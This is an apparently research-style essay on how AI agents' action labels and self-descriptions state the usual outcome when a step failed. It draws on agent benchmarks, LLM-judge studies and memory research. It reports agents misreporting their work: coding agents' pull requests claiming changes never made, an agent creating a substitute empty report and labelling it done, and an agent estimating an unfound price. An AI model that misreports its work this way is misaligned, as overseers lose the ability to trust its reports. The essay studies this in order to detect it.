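*OSWorld-Pro* defines a subgoal as infeasible when something outside the agent's control blocks it, such as a bug, a missing file or an unmet precondition. The subgoal remains infeasible if the agent makes a substitute, unless the substitute is a valid replacement. Suppose someone asks an agent to add a chart to last quarter's sales report. The agent can't find the report, so it creates an empty file with the same name and puts a chart in it. The label "Added chart to sales report" matches the clicks, the file name and the final screen, so the reader has no reason to suspect that the real report is missing.

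It can also take a while to establish that a request is impossible. *OSWorld-Pro* points out that a menu option may look absent until someone opens the right submenu. An option that ought to be in a submenu may also turn out not to exist. A labeller that describes each step as it happens may therefore have to write several labels before anyone could know that the request was impossible.

### "Updating" and "updated"

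Using the "-ing" form of the verb might avoid these errors. In run B, where the shop rejected the form, "she updated her address" is false, but "she was updating her address" seems true. Verbs like "update", "delete" and "send" describe actions with a natural end point, and their "-ing" forms can apply to an attempt that never reaches it. Verbs without an end point, such as "type", are different because anyone who was typing has typed.

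In the 1970s, the linguist David Dowty used the name "imperfective paradox" for the puzzle of what makes "was updating" true if no update ever took place. His answer, roughly, was that the sentence is true if the event would have reached its end had things taken their normal course from then on. Linguists still disagree about what "normal" should mean. For example, someone who steps into the road in front of a bus is crossing the road, even though the normal course of events from there is an accident.

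If Dowty is broadly right, "Updating delivery address" relates the actions to the result they would normally have, without implying that they had it in this run, so the label is at least not false for run B.

The "-ing" form is less suitable for the other cases. In run C, the address on file already matched the one the person typed, so continuing normally would not have changed it. "Deleting emails from X" has the same problem if there are none, and "looking for emails from X" would be safer. The "-ing" form covers attempts that could have succeeded, so a labeller still needs to find out whether there was anything to update or delete.

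Readers may also infer from either form that the step was completed. If "Updating delivery address" is followed by "Placing order", most people will assume that the address is now correct, because hardly anyone would place the order otherwise. A tick or a finishing time next to the label strengthens this inference. This is a guess rather than a measured effect, but it suggests that a label for a failed step should mention the failure.

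### When the action is redundant

Redundant actions include retries, repeated clicks and attempts to change a setting that is already as it should be. Here is a slow page:

```
16:02:10  click      "Send invoice"
16:02:14  click      "Send invoice"
16:02:19  click      "Send invoice"
16:02:21  page load  invoice 2041, "Sent"
```

If each click gets its own label, a reader who sees "Sent invoice" three times may well conclude that three invoices went out, because each past-tense label reports a completed event. Someone who succeeded on the third attempt would normally say "I tried again" or "it finally went through", which connects the attempts to each other. A labeller that handles each click separately can't make that connection because it has no information about the other clicks. Repeating "Clicked Send invoice" three times is less misleading, since people often click an unresponsive button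 more than once.

An experienced reader may make the opposite error and dismiss the repeated labels as retries when the customer actually received three copies. The word "Sent" on the last page doesn't rule this out. Someone would have to check the outbox or the customer's account to find out.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators mark a subgoal as completed only at the step where the agent first fully achieves it. Closing a dialog box afterwards doesn't complete the subgoal again, and checking a result that the agent had already confirmed counts as no progress. Under these rules, 59.8% of steps made progress and 10.6% completed a subgoal. In a run of average length, about 55 steps, that means about 33 made progress, including about six that completed a subgoal, and 22 made none. If every step were labeled as an achievement, the reader would see 55 achievements where the annotators counted about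 six.

The 40.2% of steps without progress include failed steps, steps blocked by the environment and steps unrelated to any subgoal, as well as redundant ones, so the figure isn't a rate of redundancy.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions irrelevant to the goal. Confident labels would make those steps look like steady work unless the software could detect off-task actions. Agents also differ in how long they persist with impossible subgoals. According to the language model that scored the runs, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, compared with 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. Many of those steps may be retries, but the averages don't separate retries from new approaches.

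A setting that is already in place leaves a shorter log:

```
08:40:03  tap        "Settings"
08:40:05  tap        "Network"
08:40:06  screen     Wi-Fi switch, on
```

The instruction was "Turn WiFi on", so a label based on it would be "Turned on Wi-Fi". Someone who wants to know why the phone was offline at half past eight would wrongly conclude that the Wi-Fi had been off.

This example comes from *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators inferred the goal behind recorded runs without seeing the instruction. They wrote something like "Show WiFi settings", which isn't what the user had asked for but describes better what happened. The same thing happened with instructions to open an app and install it if necessary, because the recording showed no sign of installation if the app was already on the phone.

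Switches are also hard to label, since two taps on a Wi-Fi switch return it to its original setting. The language models that Berkovitch and colleagues tested, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, frequently got the final state of a setting wrong, while people didn't. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. But a template that prints "Turned on Wi-Fi" for every tap would still mislabel the taps that turn it off.

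### When the actions serve another end

In the cases so far, the label gives the wrong outcome. A label can also be right about the outcome and wrong about the reason for it. In one of the recordings that Berkovitch and colleagues used, the user books a truck:

```
13:05:40  page load  list of trucks
13:06:22  click      "Book" (cheapest truck, the only one with 12-inch wheels)
```

The instruction was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, but both annotators thought the user wanted the cheapest one. Nothing in the recording favoured the wheels over the price, so they chose the more common reason, as a language model might have done. Their label leaves out the requirement that determined the choice. If an assistant later infers from this history that the user likes cheap trucks, it may book one with the wrong wheels.

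The study's setup favours the common reason. A model is given a series of screenshots with the action taken on each, and it writes a sentence describing what the user wanted. Berkovitch and colleagues took the recordings from collections made for training agents, in which people had carried out given instructions. They reversed the task, so the model has to work out the instruction from the recording. When several goals fit a recording, they expect the model to give the most likely one. They also asked their human annotators to write "the most likely goal".

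To compare two descriptions, they asked whether carrying out one would always fulfil the other. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" fulfils "Buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the other way round, so these two are a partial match. A full match has to work in both directions. Two people who didn't know the collections wrote descriptions for 50 web recordings and 50 phone recordings:

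| Comparison | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: person and original instruction | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Web: person and person | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Phone: person and original instruction | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Phone: person and person | 94% | 4% | 2% |

These are the figures of 80% and 76% that Cohen and colleagues cite. The results are better than they look, because most of the remaining descriptions were partial matches, either too general or too specific, and few were simply wrong.

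On the phone recordings, the two people agreed with each other 94% of the time, but with the original instruction only 76% of the time. Fifty recordings is a small sample, but 18 percentage points is a large gap. It arises because both people drew the same reasonable conclusion from the same screens, while the instruction included something the screens didn't show, such as the intention to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. As with the two model runs that labelled the customer-service agent's actions, agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

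Berkovitch and colleagues also assume, and state openly, that every run fulfilled its goal. They count it as an error if a description states something that the run didn't achieve. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for a first study, but it means that a labeller never loses points for assuming success.

Some recordings didn't fit the assumption. Before scoring descriptions by hand, Berkovitch and colleagues rejected 17% of the phone examples and about 5% of the web examples. Some of the rejected web examples had faulty screenshots. For the phone examples, the only reason they give is that the run didn't fulfil the instruction. They used the complete test sets for the automatic scoring, and these presumably contain unfulfilled goals at a similar rate, so a model's description could match the reference by stating that a goal was achieved when it wasn't.

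Ordinary computer use is messier than these collections because, as Berkovitch and colleagues acknowledge, people switch between tasks, get interrupted and change their minds. So 80% is probably optimistic for an activity history that covers a whole afternoon.

Wu and colleagues use the fact that one action can serve several goals to create more training examples of mistakes. They keep a recorded action and have a language model rewrite the instruction so that the action becomes wrong. They produced 17,557 examples this way. For example, a recording might show someone tapping "Archive" to clear an email from the inbox. If the model changes the instruction to "Delete the email", the same tap on the same screen becomes an error. A labeller that saw only the screen and the tap would have to write the same label for both versions.

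### What a log can settle

A log with screenshots could expose most wrong outcomes, because the page after the click usually shows the rejected form, the empty list or the nine photos out of twelve. For redundant actions, the log must also include the state beforehand, such as the stored address or the position of the switch. For the invoice, it must include information from outside the page.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, two people who independently annotated the same runs agreed closely on which steps completed a subgoal, with a kappa of 0.940 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed somewhat less on progress (0.869) and feasibility (0.847). Some disagreement about progress is reasonable. For example, one can defend either answer when a change to a program adds a feature but also introduces a bug.

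The best language-model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the whole run, including every screenshot and the agent's reasoning. Its scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about each step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
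| Did it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The model comes close to the human score on completion but does much worse on feasibility, where it too often assumes the usual case, that the subgoal is feasible. It judged the subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of the steps, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators. Reasoning made this worse, since the same model answered "infeasible" in 9.7% of the steps without it. In most of the cases the model missed, the evidence was presumably in the screenshots, because the human annotators had found it there.

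Some outcomes happen after the log ends. A shop may display "Order placed" and cancel the order an hour later because the item is out of stock. The label "Placed order" was right when the labeller wrote it, but a reader may think the item is on its way until they see a later record from the shop.

A log of clicks and screens can rule out some purposes but, as in run D, it can't generally show which one was the actual purpose. For the truck, even a perfect recording would leave both the price and the wheels as possible reasons. The original instruction shows which reason applied, if the software kept it and the user didn't change their mind.

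## How often do models describe the usual case instead of the actual one?

Nobody appears to have measured how often the step labels on an action log name a typical purpose instead of the actual one. Measuring this would require collecting runs that departed from the usual course and counting how many still got the usual label. Some researchers have checked model-written labels for recorded computer use, but they report only overall accuracy. Others have counted how often a model misses a departure from the usual case, but in code summaries, descriptions of code changes and verdicts on whole runs rather than in step labels.

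### Labels for recorded computer use

Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, come closest to step labels. They recorded volunteers doing routine things on websites and in desktop programs, with a screenshot for every action. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, described each step and then summarised the steps in a description of the whole task. Ten experienced annotators checked the results:

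| | Chinese tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate step descriptions | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Accurate task descriptions | 72.6% | 86.7% |

Between 13% and 28% of the descriptions were wrong. But a step description counted as accurate if it named the right element on the screen and its content, as in "Click on the 'Account & Lists' text". This checks only the operation, so a labeller could pass every time and still report updates that never happened. The task descriptions are more relevant because the annotators compared them with the user's intent, though they presumably had to infer that intent from the recording alone.

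The percentages also cover only standard tasks, where the usual description is generally right. The collection includes 200 tasks with failures, such as a click that had no effect or a lost connection, but Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy for those separately. Ten people reviewed 100 tasks in 7.8 minutes, or about 47 seconds per task, which is enough time to spot a wrong button name but perhaps not a wrong outcome that sounds plausible.

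The prompt may have encouraged such outcomes. It included an instruction to emphasise the result of the final step, since that often shows what the user wanted. But the dataset has only one screenshot per step, showing the element before the user acts on it. Unless the model had another image, it had to guess what the last click led to.

*SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) reports a better figure on different material. A model labelled frames from 61 first-person videos of coding, cooking, physical activity and daily life. Five colleagues judged 180 of the labels, and the majority accepted 88.3%, though individual annotators accepted between 76.1% and 92.8%. Labels for intents did slightly better than labels for visible activities (90% against 86.7%), even though intents are harder to see. Perhaps this is because viewers can check an activity against the picture but have no similar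 way to check a plausible intent.

Their method goes over each video several times and uses the inferred intents to revise the activity labels. "Looking at a phone" became "checking map directions" after the model inferred that the person was on the way somewhere. The revision improves the label if that inference is right, but if the person was reading a message, it replaces a true operation with a typical purpose. The annotators preferred the final labels to the first ones in 82.8% of cases, so viewers seem to like more specific labels.

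*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) has a rule that would help here. Annotators judged model-written accounts of 20 sessions, including claims about how steps fit together, such as that someone repeated an action until a condition held. They had to mark such a claim wrong if it was plausible but the recording gave no direct evidence for it. Two annotators agreed on 85% of 995 judgments, but their kappa was only 0.48, partly because most answers on some questions were positive, so they would often have agreed by chance.

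Comparison with human labels can also be partly circular. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report generally high agreement between MAP and their annotators, but for two of their three collections the annotators had no video and relied on the trace and the written observations and reasoning stored with it. One of these collections, AgentNet, comes from *OpenCUA*, where a language model wrote the reasoning afterwards. If that reasoning assumed a usual purpose, an annotator could easily have repeated it, and the agreement would count as a success for MAP.

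Other results provide little evidence about outcomes. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) rates how similar model-written captions are to 354 human descriptions but doesn't count errors. In *GUI Action Narrator* (2024), GPT-4o, the best model of the time, described only 19.5% of recorded actions correctly. At that accuracy, the labels often got the operation itself wrong.

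### Summaries of altered programs

Researchers can alter a program so that it departs from the usual case, and they then know exactly what the departure is. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, asked GPT-4 to explain a program in plain English, then altered the program and asked for a new explanation in a fresh session. A person compared the two explanations and tried to identify the alteration from them. The same could be done with an action log, for instance by replacing the page that follows a click.

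They removed, repeated or moved a statement, changed a constant, or changed an operator such as "greater than". Each of 12 programs, which GPT-4 had largely written, got 27 alterations, making 324 in all. Two people classified every case and agreed on 96.6%. The explanations reflected 38.9% of the alterations overall, with large differences between kinds of program:

| Program | Alterations reflected |
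|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class (data bundled with its functions) | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, with parts running at the same time | 17.3% |

Program length also made a difference. The median program was 60 lines long when the explanation reflected the alteration and 116 when it didn't. Neither the location nor the type of alteration made a significant difference.

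In some failures, GPT-4 described the standard behaviour. One program stored numbers in a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest number comes first. Its function for finding the minimum ended like this before and after the alteration:

```
original:   return self.heap[0]     (first element: the smallest)
altered:    return self.heap[-1]    (last element: usually not the smallest)
```

GPT-4 explained both versions as returning the smallest element. The function was still called `get_min`, and functions with that name normally return the minimum, but this one did not.

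In another program, a function printed each customer's name and wallet balance. Khatib and colleagues changed it to print the contents of the shopping cart but left the text "Wallet: " in front. GPT-4 still explained that the function printed wallet balances. Button names pose the same risk for step labels, because a button marked "Save" suggests that something was saved even if nothing was.

In other failures, the explanation was too general to show the change. One function looked up an item's group. The altered version found the group but returned nothing, which would break the rest of the program. The explanations of both versions described the search but not what the function returned, so a reader could not tell the versions apart. An equally general label for the address form would be "Used the address form", which is true of every run and so gives the reader little information.

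Only the heap and wallet errors correspond to typical-purpose labels, since the general explanation would mislead nobody about the return value. Khatib and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two kinds of failure, so the share of missed alterations is an upper limit on typical-purpose errors. The limit is rough because some responses counted as catching the alteration were also flawed. They mention that a model often pointed out an alteration and then described the function as if it worked as intended.

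They repeated the test on 50 short programs by human authors, with three alterations each, and compared GPT-4 with a newer model:

| Alteration | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Operator changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Constant changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 | 49.3% | 85.3% |

That is a large improvement, but it took longer than Khatib and colleagues suggest. They date GPT-5.2 to January 2025 and describe 14 months of progress, but OpenAI released it in December 2025, about 25 months after the version of GPT-4 they used. One person classified these cases for both models. More importantly, most of the programs consisted of a single function. GPT-4 fell from 76.5% to 17.3% as programs became more complex, and the comparison doesn't show how far GPT-5.2 would fall on more complex programs.

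In more than 48% of the cases GPT-5.2 caught, it called the altered code a bug, predicted a crash or used similar words. Khatib and colleagues suspect that it may be recognising deviations from familiar algorithms rather than working out what the code does. If so, the result should carry over better to a rejected form, which looks wrong, than to someone changing an address to see a delivery charge, which looks normal.

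The share of wrong labels in a log would be lower than these rates, because every program in the test had been altered, whereas most steps in a log go as usual. In *OSWorld-Pro*, agents failed to complete about 15% of the subgoals they attempted. If the same share of steps in a log departed from the usual course, a labeller that missed departures as often as GPT-5.2 would mislabel about 2% of all steps, and one that missed them as often as GPT-4 would mislabel about 8%. The first labeller's low overall error rate would hide the fact that it missed one failure in seven.

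Results on real logs could be better or worse than this. A message such as "Enter a postcode" is much easier to notice than a `0` that has become a `-1`. But a program contains everything needed to work out what it does, while a log may not include the page after the click. GPT-4 also had whole paragraphs to mention a change, and a step label is only a few words long.

### Descriptions of code changes

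Coding agents also describe their own work, so their descriptions are more like the labels in an agent interface. After changing code, an agent can open a pull request, a proposal to add the change to a project, with a title and description for reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that strongly mismatched the code changes.

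Nobody could read that many by hand, so they used a score between 0 and 1 that combines three simple checks:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type check measures whether the kinds of file mentioned in the description, such as tests or documentation, are among the changed files. Task type measures whether the wording suits the category of change, such as a bug fix. A description that scores below 0.61 counts as strongly mismatched. If an agent claims to have added tests but changed no test file, the file-type score can fall to 0. The total then can't exceed 0.6, so this error alone can make a description count as strongly mismatched.

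The score doesn't depend on what the code means. Suppose an agent writes "Fixed the rounding error in the invoice total and added a test", but it changed the rounding somewhere else and the test checks nothing. The description would still pass, because the right kinds of file changed and the wording suits a bug fix.

Two people labelled 600 pull requests by hand to find out how much the score misses. The score's precision was 0.742 and its recall was 0.548, so it missed nearly half of the strong mismatches. The published figures are consistent with 42 such mismatches, of which the score found 23.

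So 1.7% is too low. Of the 406 flagged descriptions, about 301 should be real mismatches. If those are 54.8% of the total, there are about 550, or 2.4% of all pull requests. But Gong and colleagues chose the 600 from across the range of scores, so their sample probably contains more low scores than the full collection, and recall in the full collection may be worse. Applying the error rate among the sample's unflagged descriptions, 19 in 569, to all 22,841 unflagged ones adds about 763 mismatches and brings the total to 4.6%. This is probably too high, because the unflagged descriptions in the sample are likely to have lower scores than most. The true share of strong mismatches may well be between 2.4% and 4.6%.

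These figures exclude partly correct descriptions, which counted as aligned. An agent that claimed three changes but made only two could therefore pass, as might the label "Uploaded holiday photos" when only nine of twelve photos were uploaded.

Gong and colleagues did include partly right descriptions when they sorted 432 mismatches by hand. In 45.4% the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, in 22.0% it left out significant ones, and in 18.8% the description was generic or incomplete. These shares come from a different, broader set than the 1.7%, so multiplying them by it wouldn't give the rate of false claims among all pull requests.

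In some cases, an agent that claims a change it never made may have described the work too early, even though the result looks like a typical-purpose label. The share of strong mismatches was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, another coding agent. Of Copilot's classified mismatches, 74.0% were claims of changes not made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 strongly mismatched requests. These findings would make sense if many of the mismatched descriptions were announcements that the agent never revised, like an "Install dependencies" label that stays in place after the installation fails. A better model wouldn't help much with those unless the software prompted it for a new description at the end.

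Pull requests also leave out much of what can go wrong in an action log, because an agent that gets stuck early may never open one. An agent that does open one can consult a complete record of its changes. In a graphical interface, the agent may have no record of whether a click worked, so the real rate for ordinary steps there is probably higher than these low percentages.

### Failed runs that a model accepts

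Models that judge agents provide evidence from actual action logs. A model that has the screenshots of a failed run and still judges the run successful would probably also give the failed step its usual label.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency agreement bias. They had models judge about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena for websites and OSWorld for desktop programs. According to scripts with access to the final state, the agents had succeeded in 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks. Each judge was given the task and the whole run, shown as pairs of screenshots and actions, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as accepting the run.

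Their remedy has the model think about the task before it judges the run. It first gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a good solution would involve. Then it judges the run with that text in front of it. The table gives the judges' errors with and without this extra step, for five of the models:

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | With the extra step | Successful runs not accepted | With the extra step |
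|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

Without the extra step, most of the judges were far better at confirming success than at noticing failure. For example, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain type searched for that type, put the first result in the cart and stopped. It hadn't sorted by price or checked out, but the judge accepted the run and gave reasons. Such a search usually comes before a purchase, so the verdict describes how a run like this usually ends.

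Several common techniques made little difference. On VisualWebArena, having the judge reason step by step raised the share of failures it detected from 44% to only 47%, and a majority vote over several answers raised it to 48%. Voting can't help much if a single answer about a failed run is wrong about half the time, since the majority will often be wrong too. Removing the "partial success" option lowered the share to 36%. A labeller that has to choose between "Updated delivery address" and "Failed to update delivery address" may have the same trouble with a run that partly succeeded.

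The remedy works by having the model describe the usual case. A model that knows how one normally finds the cheapest product can fill in steps the agent skipped, but if it writes those steps down first, it can use them as a checklist. It then rejects more successful runs, though some of those rejections are defensible. For example, the scripts accept an agent that happens to buy the cheapest product without comparing prices, but a stricter judge may not.

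All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested two existing judge designs with their original models and again with GPT-5.2. People had labelled the runs, 140 in one set and 106 in the other, all by a small web agent called Fara-7B. The last row is a new design by Rosset and colleagues, the Universal Verifier:

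| Judge design and model | Failed runs accepted (first set / second set) | Successful runs rejected (first set / second set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With the newer model, both older designs accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. On the first set, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the successful runs. A labeller with this tendency would rarely claim a false success but would often report a failure that never happened.

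The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it receives the run, much as Andrade and colleagues recommend. It then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. With the same model, it accepted fewer failed runs than either older design, so part of the problem comes from how the software presents the evidence.

The human labels in such comparisons aren't perfect either. For the second set, annotators first judged the runs on their own, then read the verifier's verdict and reasons. They then changed 16.6% of their judgments about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had missed. If that is right, people share some of the bias, and comparisons with unaided human labels may understate it in models.

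Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), people judged 44 of 100 runs successful, and a judge based on Qwen 3.5 accepted ten of the other 56 (17.9%). A judge based on Anthropic's Sonnet accepted fewer. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge disagreed with human graders on 148 individual criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so it showed almost no bias. GPT-5.4, tried as an alternative judge, was too strict.

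Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested still newer models. They gave four judges 47 failed and 10 successful runs by a coding agent and asked for the first mistake in each, with "no mistake" as a possible answer:

| Judge | "No mistake" in a failed run | Mistake reported in a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
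| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |

The newest judges almost never passed a failed run. But a prompt that asks for the first mistake implies that there is one, and there were only ten successful runs. A mistake reported in a successful run also isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the agent may have made a mistake and then corrected it. When annotators instead worked from plain pages showing the task and the steps, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "no mistake" for 11 of 30 failed runs, and a human annotator did so for 7. So agreement bias has not clearly disappeared, and how the question is asked seems to matter as much as which model answers it.

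The judges also had trouble finding the step where a run went wrong. Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chance of success after many of the steps in each failed run by restarting it from those points, about 331 times per run, and counting how often it succeeded. Of 95 steps that the judges had named and that Shen and colleagues tested directly, 64 had not lowered that chance. The judges identified the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers. Even a model that reliably recognises a failed run may therefore put the failure in the wrong step label and leave the usual phrase on the step that caused it.

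## Why do readers rarely notice the mismatch?

Someone who sees "Updated delivery address" above run B has little reason to look further, because they expected that phrase. They won't see the page asking for a postcode unless they open the step. Magentic-UI works much like this. Its links to screenshots sit beside the individual actions, and a collapsed plan step shows only a summary of those actions. This design is sensible, since hardly anyone wants to read 55 log entries, but it means people choose which steps to open mostly by their labels.

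Typical-purpose labels don't help readers choose which steps to open, because a failed step's label looks the same as a successful one's. Suppose one of 55 steps failed and the reader opens five. If nothing else in the run points to the failure, the chance of opening the failed step is 5 in 55, or about 9%. The chance is lower if the reader starts with labels that look odd, because the failed step's label looks normal.

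Opening every step to check its label takes too long. If one label in fifty is wrong and each takes half a minute to check, a reader spends an average of 25 minutes finding each wrong label. Most people would rather skip the checks, which is the right choice for most runs.

Approving a plan beforehand doesn't help people notice the mismatch either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. A user who approved "Change the delivery address" approved both run A and run B, because the plan didn't show that the postcode was missing.

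### Filling in the routine

Readers miss the mismatch partly because the evidence is hidden and partly because they fill in the usual course of events themselves. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) studied this second cause with stories about routines such as eating in a restaurant or seeing a doctor. It used Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's term "script" for a person's general knowledge of how such a routine goes.

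People's scripts were very similar. Bower and colleagues asked 161 students to list the things people generally do in one of five situations. The restaurant lists contained 730 actions, and only four were mentioned by only one student each. So the person who writes a template for a common task and the person who reads its output probably have the same sequence in mind.

In another experiment, 30 students marked where stories about routines divided into parts, and they largely agreed. Bower and colleagues found that one short sentence, such as "The doctor examined her", could stand in for each part, which is more or less what a step label does. Such a sentence depends little on the details, since this one would fit an examination that found flu as well as one that found nothing.

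They then tested what people remember. Eighteen students read 18 short stories, each with about eight of the roughly 20 actions in its script. After 20 minutes on a different task, the students wrote down each story as close to word for word as they could. When a story was the only one they had read from its script, they wrote down an average of 4.2 actions, of which 0.8 (19%) belonged to the script but had not been in the story.

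The proportion rose when students had read more than one story with the same script, such as one about a doctor and one about a dentist. It was 31% with two stories and 28% with three. Bower and colleagues had expected it to keep rising and couldn't explain why it didn't.

A larger experiment with 45 students tested recognition instead. Half an hour after reading the stories, the students rated sentences from 1 ("very sure I did not read this") to 7 ("very sure I did read it"). Some sentences came from the stories, some described typical actions that the stories had left out, and some were false, usually because they matched a character with somebody else's action. These were the average ratings:

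| Sentence | One story from the script | Two stories | Three stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the story | 5.46 | 5.40 | 5.59 |
| Typical action, not in the story | 3.91 | 4.62 | 4.81 |
| False sentence | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

A rating of 3.91 is just below the middle of the scale, so after one story the students were unsure whether they had read the typical actions. After two or three stories, they leaned towards thinking they had.

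Some of this was confusion between stories. A student who had read that John checked in with the doctor's receptionist might later think Bill had checked in at the dentist's. But ratings also rose for typical actions that none of the stories mentioned, from 3.49 with one story to 4.75 with two or three. Bower and colleagues warn that they hadn't balanced the materials for this comparison.

Their preferred explanation is that reading a story leaves two traces in memory. One is a record of the sentences, which fades. The other is a general activation of the script, including the actions the story left out. Later, "Bill checked in with the dentist's receptionist" seems familiar, and the reader can no longer tell whether they read it in the story or know it from their own visits to waiting rooms. Similar stories make this worse because they all activate the same script.

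An activity history consists largely of such near-identical stories. Someone who has changed addresses in a dozen online shops may well remember a confirmation page for run B that the shop never displayed, especially if the label in the history supports the memory. This is an extrapolation, because the students read about other people and had no log to consult.

In their last experiment, however, people remembered departures from a script better than routine actions when the departure affected the character's goal. The message "Enter a postcode" is such a departure, because the parcel can't go to Mill Lane without one. Someone who saw the message would probably remember it, so the problem arises earlier, when the label gives readers no reason to look.

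Knowing the purpose of a set of actions can also change how people remember them. In a study by Owens, Bower and Black (1979), *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, people read about a character's dull activities. Only some readers knew what the character was worrying about, such as an unwanted pregnancy. In later tests of recall and recognition, those readers distorted much of the dull material. Owens and colleagues suggest that people use a motive to decide what actions mean, how much they matter and how they are connected.

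The log of run D fits an abandoned order and a price check equally well, so a reader may remember whichever one the heading gives as the purpose.

### Words that nearly fit

People can also miss an error while looking straight at it. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew it was Noah. Psychologists now call this the Moses illusion. The error was obvious when the question named Nixon instead. People seem to check whether a word suits the topic, and Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass.

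As a label for run B, "Updated delivery address" is like the question about Moses, while "Cancelled gym membership" would be like the one about Nixon. If anything, the reader of a label has a harder task than the people who answered the question. Those people could have caught the error from memory, but someone returning to an agent's run may have no idea what the shop did.

Explanations can also reassure people when they have no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got sentences that had the form of an explanation but no information. People trusted the system about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have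 missed a moderate difference, so it's weak evidence that the two are equally persuasive.

Labels that would be the same after a failure resemble those empty explanations, because they contain no information about the outcome. But a label like "Updated delivery address" does show which form the agent used, and such labels may be more persuasive because readers can easily confirm that this detail is true.

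None of these experiments tested step labels. They make it plausible that readers would accept a wrong label if it describes the usual case, but they can't show how often this happens in software, where a reader may be able to open screenshots with one click and have a reason to care about the result.

### Checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a situation much closer to reading step labels. In three studies with 12 participants each, participants checked work that an agent had done in Magentic-UI. All of them worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

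In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, step in or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In the one wrong pizza order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the log listed three added items but the cart held two. The participant read the log, which matched their request exactly, and accepted the false entry even though Magentic-UI showed the contradicting evidence in a browser panel next to it.

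In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. A step label like "Looked up ticket prices" would cover both a price the agent found and one it estimated. The estimate probably also looked like an ordinary ticket price, so the total would not have seemed strange.

With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the section for appetisers, although its heading was visible on the screen. An error like this is hard to find in any list of actions, because the reader has to think of an action that isn't listed. One participant later said that they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

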